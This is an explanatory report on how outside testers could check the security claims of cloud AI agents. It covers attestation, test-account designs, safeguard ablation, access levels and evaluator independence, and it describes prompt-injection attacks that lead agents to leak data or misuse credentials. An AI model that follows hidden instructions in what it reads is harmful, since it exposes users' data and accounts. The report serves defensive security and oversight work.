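Drinor Selmanaj, of the security company Sentry, found a flaw in the program that sets up each PCC server as it starts. The program did not properly check where it put the files it unpacked, so an attacker in a privileged position on the network could add their own files with full administrator rights. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that Selmanaj used the flaw to redirect the server's monitoring data to a machine he controlled.

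According to The Space Lab's *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Let a Researcher Write Files as Root* (2026), the data included the timing and length of requests but, in the published work, no prompt text. Selmanaj also compared the tampered server with a clean one and found no difference in the parts of the attestation he could inspect. Apple's hardware had measured the published software, which was running, but apparently not the files that set where it sent monitoring data.

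Selmanaj worked in the research environment, and nobody has reported an attack on Apple's real servers. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) lists PCC Release 5E290.3 as the fixed version, and Apple paid him $150,000. His discovery is some evidence in favour of Apple's openness, because he found the flaw with Apple's own tools. Sentry adds that a function that should have validated the configuration was empty in the published source code, though an architecture summary would probably have listed that validation as a safeguard.

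The case also shows what an audit of controls can miss. Apple's SOC 3 reports cover the processes for setting up PCC servers, but the flaw was in the code that sets them up. MITRE's entry lists all releases before the fix as affected, so the flaw was probably there for most or all of the audited period. An auditor could have correctly found that Apple followed its procedures throughout.

### Where the guarantee ends

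Attestation can establish that a machine started with particular software and, if the measurement includes them, particular settings. This lets outsiders check that users get the version that testers attacked. In the earlier example, an outsider who was 80% confident of each of four matches was about 41% confident that a finding carried over to another product. If attestation made her certain of the component and version, her confidence would rise to 0.8², or 64%. If it also covered the configuration, her confidence would rise to 80%. No measurement can remove the remaining doubt, which is about the attacker.

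Code with a matching measurement can still have flaws. Claude Cowork's filter let documents out to an attacker's account while the sandbox worked as designed, and an attested copy would have done the same. A match also doesn't show that anyone has examined the code. A user's device would accept a release that Apple published an hour ago, even if no researcher had opened it yet. The log does preserve the evidence if someone later finds a problem.

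Attestation could also confirm that an agent is running the exact model that red-teamers attacked, so that their results apply to it. But a malicious email that succeeded against that model 0.2% of the time would succeed just as often on an attested server.

### Which parts of an agent could be attested

PCC servers do not retain user data after a request. A cloud agent, however, has to remember the user, stay signed in to her accounts and fetch material from other people's computers, so attestation would cover some of its parts much better than others:

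| Part of the agent | What attestation could establish | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Model and agent loop | Which model and code are running | Whether hidden text can mislead the model |
| VM and its host | Which operating system, hypervisor and firmware started | Undiscovered flaws in them |
| Credential broker | Which code handles the tokens | Harmful requests that the broker's rules allow |
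| Egress control | Which filter and, if measured, which policy is in force | Whether the policy is too generous |
| Memory, files and cookies | Very little, because they are private and always changing | Whether an attacker has planted something in them |
| Connected accounts and websites | Nothing, unless their operators offer attestation too | What happens to the data there |

The egress row may be the most valuable to an outsider. The published accounts of NebuSec's attack on Muse don't make clear whether Sentinel's policy or its code was to blame. If Meta published Sentinel's policy and attested it, researchers could look for overly permissive rules before an attacker exploited them. Unmitigated Risk describes such a system, in which a hash of the policy accompanies each decision.

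A provider could also encrypt the agent's memory so that only attested software can open it. This would help keep out the provider's own staff, but it would not remove a false memory the agent saved after reading a malicious page.

Timing is another difficulty. An iPhone checks a PCC server before sending it a request, but a cloud agent works overnight while the user's devices are off. The provider may update the software during that time, so the user's device would have to decide in advance which later releases to trust, or another machine would have to check them for it.

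Apple's new Siri AI may be the closest thing to an attested personal agent. Business Standard's *Apple AI now runs on Google, Nvidia tech* reports that it can search a user's emails and messages, use information from the web and take actions across apps. Apple says it extended PCC to Google's data centres for the most demanding tasks, including "agentic tool-use". Siri AI therefore reads text from strangers and can act on it, and attesting the servers does not stop it from following instructions hidden in that text.

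The launch descriptions of Duet, Muse and Spark describe no comparable check, so users have to take each company's word for what is running. The difference is clearest with Muse, because Meta admits that its staff technically could look at users' data, while Apple designed PCC so that even its own administrators cannot.

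## What access outside testers would need

Attestation can show an outsider which code a cloud agent runs, but testers still have to attack that code to learn whether it is secure. The access they need depends on the claim they are testing. One ordinary account is enough to check whether Duet requests approval before sending a message. Checking whether one user's virtual machine can reach another's requires at least two accounts and a way to run code in one of them.

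### The least access for each claim

| Claim | Least access that could test it | What would refute it | What testers could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user's agent cannot reach another user's data | Several test accounts, with permission to run code in their VMs | Marked data from one account turns up in another | Escapes to a server that holds no other test account |
| The model never sees credentials | Dummy passwords and tokens in the test accounts, and the broker's logs | A dummy secret appears somewhere the agent can read | Copies in encoded form or in places the testers cannot search |
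| Private data cannot leave unnoticed | A monitored network and the filter rules | Marked data reaches the testers' own server without an approval | Routes that nobody thought to try |
| Risky actions need the user's approval | Control of web pages and emails that the agent reads, and dummy money to spend | The agent acts without approval, or does something other than what the user approved | Whether tired users would notice a bad request |

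Testers should use two accounts of their own to test isolation, so that a successful attack exposes nobody's real data. They store a marked file in one account, run code in the other account's VM and look for the mark. They should also send requests from outside the VMs, because the flaw for which Meta paid its largest Muse bounty was in a service in front of the VMs.

Test accounts alone are a poor way to test the hypervisor. An escape from a VM leads first to the physical server under it, and the second test account is probably on another server. If a company places *k* accounts at random on *H* servers, the chance that at least two share a server is

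1 − (1 − 1/*H*)(1 − 2/*H*) … (1 − (*k* − 1)/*H*).

With 1,000 servers, two accounts have a 0.1% chance of sharing one, and testers would need 38 accounts for an even chance that some pair does. The company can solve this by putting two test accounts on the same server, preferably one without customers.

To check whether credentials leak, the testers create secrets that open only accounts they own, then search the agent's files, memory and prompts for those exact strings. They also review the broker's logs, which record each use of a secret and the request behind it. If an email with a hidden instruction causes the broker to attach a token to a harmful request, the testers will see the misuse in the logs even though the token never leaked.

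The testers should record network traffic outside the VM, because an attacker who controls the VM can tamper with records inside it. Encryption hides the content of that traffic, so they may also need the gateway's logs. If they can read the filter rules, they can look for one that is too broad and test it directly, which saves a lot of guessing.

Authorisation tests also need many attempts. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test and compare its starting assumption to a legal presumption, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. If testers presume that an agent is secure, a few failed attacks won't overturn that presumption, so the company benefits from allowing only a short test. If they instead presume that attacks succeed at least 0.1% of the time, the rule of three means they need about 3,000 independent failed attacks, with no successes, to reject that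 presumption.

At five minutes per task, 3,000 attempts take 250 hours on one account or 25 hours on ten. Ruling out a rate of 0.01% would take ten accounts more than ten days of nonstop testing. An ordinary subscription with usage limits and automatic bans is unlikely to allow that much testing.

### What deeper access adds

With the access in the table, testers can catch an agent breaking a claim, but they will be slow to find faults in code they cannot see. Source code helps most with the parts a company wrote itself, such as the broker, the egress filter and the approval service. A tester without the code might never have guessed the request label behind Meta's authentication flaw, but someone reading the code could have asked who else could add that label.

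A staging copy is a duplicate of the service without any customers. Testers can crash it or try to escape from its VMs, which would be reckless on a live server, and then reset it. The company can also freeze it while two teams search it separately, so that both examine the same version and the overlap between their findings is meaningful. But its settings may differ from those of the live service, so testers also need to read the deployed configuration, including the firewall rules, the default permissions and the list of active safeguards.

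Testers can measure how much each safeguard contributes by switching them off one at a time. Suppose 2 of 1,000 attacks succeed against an agent with both a classifier and an approval card. If 2 still succeed without the card but 60 succeed without the classifier, then the classifier is important against these attacks and the card adds no protection beyond what the classifier provides.

Turning off one safeguard at a time can mislead testers when safeguards back each other up. If 2 attacks succeed with only one of two safeguards off but 90 succeed with both off, each safeguard looks useless on its own. Testing every combination avoids this problem, but five safeguards have 32 combinations, so testers may have to choose the most important combinations.

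It may be even more useful to let testers issue commands directly as the agent, without going through the model. They could then attack the sandbox, broker and egress filter without first finding a prompt injection that works, and their results would remain relevant when the company replaces the model. Pluto Security had close to this kind of access with Claude Managed Agents, but a consumer agent might refuse the same commands, and testers would then learn little about its sandbox.

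Finally, testers need access again after the company fixes what they found. The fix may not work, or it may open another route.

### Why queries alone are not enough

Most research on testers' access is about models. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss too much. No one can try every possible input to a model, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

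Black-box access also prevents auditors from studying components separately. If an attack fails, they cannot tell whether the model resisted it or a filter caught it. With white-box access, they can calculate which changes to an input would bring the model closer to failure, which is often much more efficient than trial and error. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which includes source code, documentation, deployment details and the developer's own test results.

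"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" compares black-box auditing to judging software without reading or modifying its source code. For a cloud agent, this is literally true of the broker and the egress filter, which are ordinary software. Outside-the-box access, which includes code and documentation, is therefore probably more useful to an agent's testers than access to the inside of the model.

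Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. They point out that models with the same training data, training method or architecture can behave quite differently, so an auditor can't tell from any of these how the finished model will behave. Querying the model produces evidence about the system that people will use. Queries also reveal few trade secrets, cost relatively little, and let an auditor repeat the same test after the developer changes the model.

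The two papers disagree less than this suggests. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is sometimes not enough, for example because it cannot show whether developers followed good practice. Their main reservation is that auditors often do not need access to the entire training process.

Testers need both the agent's code and access to the running agent. The same code can run with a strict egress filter, a lax one or none, so reading it does not establish what the live service does. If a company will provide only one of these, the running agent is the better choice, because a successful attack on it directly refutes a claim about the product's security.

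### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues distinguish access to a model, information about it and time to test it, then combine them into three access levels (ALs). These levels describe only what testers receive, unlike the assurance levels of Brundage and colleagues. The last column below adapts the access levels to a cloud agent and is not part of Charnock and colleagues' proposal.

| Level | Access to the model | Some of the information | Time | Rough equivalent for a cloud agent |
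|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safety training and the option to switch off classifiers | Standing instructions, tools and permissions, a list of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Test accounts, removable safeguards and a description of every control |
| AL2 | Grey-box, including further training on the testers' data and classifier responses | Tool configurations and detailed testing methods | At least 20 business days | Logs from the broker, egress filter and approval service, with the deployed configuration |
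| AL3 | White-box | Design of the software around the model, filter thresholds, full internal reports | More than 20 business days | Source code and full control of a staging copy |

Charnock and colleagues took the figure of 20 business days from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. In January 2026, they knew of no company that had given outside evaluators longer. They considered AL2 clearly within reach for leading developers. They also warned that a model may change enough in that time for the released version to differ from the one tested, which is a good reason to freeze the version.

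Their order of priority does not suit an agent product. Testers get the design of the software around the model only at AL3, alongside the model's internal calculations. Someone testing a credential broker needs that design from the first day and may never need the calculations. The tests also differ in purpose. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities remove safeguards to find out what a model can do, but an agent's testers also have to attack the product with every safeguard on, because customers will use it that way.

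The time requirement also needs adapting. One person working for 20 business days could spend only five days on each of the four claims, and few people are expert in both hypervisors and prompt injection. Four people would have 80 working days in total, which still isn't much for a large product but would allow a specialist for each claim.

More access of one kind does not make up for a lack of another. Charnock and colleagues note that extra documents do little for evaluators who have no time to read them. A team with only three days would likewise get little use from an agent's source code.

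### Permission, independence and publication

Many countries make it a crime to enter a computer system without authorisation, so testers need written permission that names the systems, accounts, dates and kinds of attack. The company should also promise in writing not to sue them or close their accounts for testing within those terms. The US Justice Department has told its prosecutors since 2022 not to charge good-faith security research as hacking, but that policy does not stop private lawsuits or bind other countries. Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbors", legal protections for auditors and researchers who act in good faith and follow established practices.

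A company can give permission only for systems it controls, but a cloud agent visits other people's websites and may run in another company's data centre. Testers should therefore use their own shops, inboxes and web pages, and block the agent's access to everything else. They should check the block before each run, since Anthropic's July 2026 incidents happened on machines that everyone involved believed were offline. Someone at the company should be able to stop the agent immediately, and the agreement should specify who warns an outside organisation if the agent reaches it despite the block.

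Testers' independence depends partly on money. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. The letter says that an AI company should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings.

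One of the first appointments appears to conflict with the second condition. Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, but the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. Accenture's evaluators may still do honest work, but readers of a favourable report cannot easily tell whether the business relationship influenced it.

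Letting a company choose its own tester creates a similar problem, because the company can pick one known to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms of engagement to prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry. The company could also pay into a fund and let an outside body choose the testers.

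Testers also need the right to publish. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* cites a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic later agreed to better terms with METR. It cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier still need approval to publish.

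Testers may have to wait to publish a security report while the company fixes the flaws. The agreement should set a deadline for publication, because a company that can delay the report until it declares a flaw fixed has little reason to fix it quickly.

### What developers object

Developers worry most about trade secrets. Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models from METR by default because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR's team works separately from colleagues on other projects, which reduces the risk of a leak. Companies can also have testers read code on site, give them accounts that expire, and keep records of what they open. Casper and colleagues suggest that a company's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because developers regularly hire each other's staff.

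The objection is weaker for agent security than for research on models, because testers don't need the model's weights or training data. Even source code may be less sensitive than companies suggest. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated, and it is hard to defend for a broker or an egress filter, where a fault may depend on the order of two steps.

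Testers bound by confidentiality can still remember a good design, though, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that they might unintentionally carry such knowledge to a competitor. Redaction may also leave readers unable to judge the conclusion, because NDTV reports that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can be relevant to a model's risks.

A list of unfixed weaknesses would be valuable to criminals. Small teams, encrypted storage and delayed publication work well for ordinary software flaws, because the details become much less dangerous once everyone has the fix. They work less well for prompt injection, because a developer may block one attack text without removing the underlying weakness. Testers can then publish which boundary failed and how often the attack succeeded, but they may have to withhold the attack text indefinitely.

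Cost is a modest obstacle for the largest companies. At an assumed $2,500 a day, 80 working days would cost $200,000, about a sixth of what Meta had paid in Muse bounties by early November. The company's engineers would also have to build the staging copy and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate the work and using standard protocols to shorten negotiations. These measures would help a start-up less, because $200,000 might be a large part of its budget. If several start-ups rent the same sandbox from one provider, they could split the cost of testing it and pay separately only for tests of their own code.

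Testing can also delay a release by a month or more, especially if it uncovers serious flaws. Starting earlier can avoid some of this delay. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the final version of a model misses risks that arise during development. For an agent, testers could examine the VM and broker while the company is still training the model, then test everything together at the end.

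A waitlist gives outside testers more time. Duet's preview ran for more than three weeks without a wider release, and testers could have used that time while only a few customers were exposed. But a late change may still require another round of testing, and a company that waits for it may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't wait.

The risk to users' data has the most complete solution. Testers can use dummy accounts and a staging copy, and Anthropic withholds customer data even from METR. These arrangements fail when testers need real records, for example to learn whether somebody has already exploited a flaw. The company's staff can search the records and give the testers the totals, but the testers then have to trust the search.

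### Who can require access

Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories are to give external evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues interpret this as requiring at least black-box access before release, though they admit other interpretations are possible. The Code covers systemic risks, which they take to include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation. An attack that uses a hidden instruction to steal one user's email does not clearly fit any of these.

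The European Commission has stronger powers under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act. It can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model, including source code. It can do this to check compliance when other information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. Its enforcement powers over these models date from August 2026. However, the power applies to models, so a company could argue that a credential broker is not part of one.

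California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation of a company's own framework. The law's effect therefore depends heavily on what companies promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and many commitments used phrases such as "may consider". If a framework is that vague, outsiders would struggle to show that a company had broken it by refusing access to testers.

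### What the September pledges have produced

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Both companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent outside assessment.

Anthropic named Accenture in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) and announced METR's access in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them, Apollo Research and Transluce, published their own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the work of the other two.

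| Company | Outside team | What the team examines |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR, six people | Risks, incidents and practices across the company |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report |
| Anthropic | Accenture's AI business, Faculty | Models' behaviour, resistance to attack and safeguards |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research, six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them |
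| OpenAI | Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings | Models during training |
| OpenAI | METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
| OpenAI | Transluce, an AI research organisation, for six weeks | OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour, such as deception |

None of these descriptions mentions testing the sandbox, credential broker or egress filter of a consumer agent. METR's work at Anthropic could come closest, because its staff can see roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. If they examine Duet's containment, their report may become the best outside evidence about it. The closest completed precedent is still CAISI's 2025 attack on ChatGPT agent.

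Assessors' access at OpenAI is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the partners credible and the work valuable but says it does not meet Altman's commitment.

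An agent's testers would need a staging copy more than internal messages. Talking with the engineers would also be more useful than reading those messages, because the people who built a broker usually know which parts they rushed.

### A minimum package for a pre-release test

A company that wanted outsiders to test its agent properly before release could offer this:

1. A written agreement that permits the attacks, promises no legal action, sets a publication deadline and makes payment independent of the findings.
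2. One frozen version for at least 20 business days, with a team that covers prompt injection, web services and VM isolation.
3. At least ten test accounts with high usage limits, filled with dummy data and secrets, including two on the same physical server.
4. Web pages, inboxes and shops that the testers control, on a monitored network that blocks other destinations.
5. A staging copy in which testers can run code as the agent and switch safeguards off separately.
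6. The egress rules, the deployed configuration, and logs from the broker, egress filter and approval service.
7. Source code for the components the company wrote to enforce its security claims, which testers may have to read on site.
8. A retest of every serious fix, followed by a short test of the version that customers will receive.

The package leaves out the model's weights, its training data and most internal documents. If a company refuses to show its source code, testers can still run a useful test with the other items, though they would probably miss more of the faults that depend on implementation details. The test would suffer more if they couldn't run code as the agent, because they might then spend most of their 20 days trying to mislead the model and never reach the sandbox.

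The public report should name the testers and disclose who chose them, who paid them and what other business they do with the company. It should give the test dates, the version and settings tested, and any access the testers asked for but did not get. For each claim, it should state how long the testers worked, how many attacks they tried and which safeguards were on. An entry on isolation might read: "Two testers spent eight days running code in one account's VM and could not reach marked data in another account on the same server. The company did not provide its hypervisor settings."

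Brundage and colleagues recommend letting the company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. They also suggest giving boards, and sometimes regulators, the full report when the public version is redacted. The public version should say where the redactions are and whether the testers agreed with them.

The report should also give the number of serious flaws, list the claims they disproved, and separate the fixes that the testers checked from those the company only reported. If any flaws remain unfixed at launch, it should identify the claims they affect. A user deciding whether to connect her email can use that information without knowing how the attacks work.
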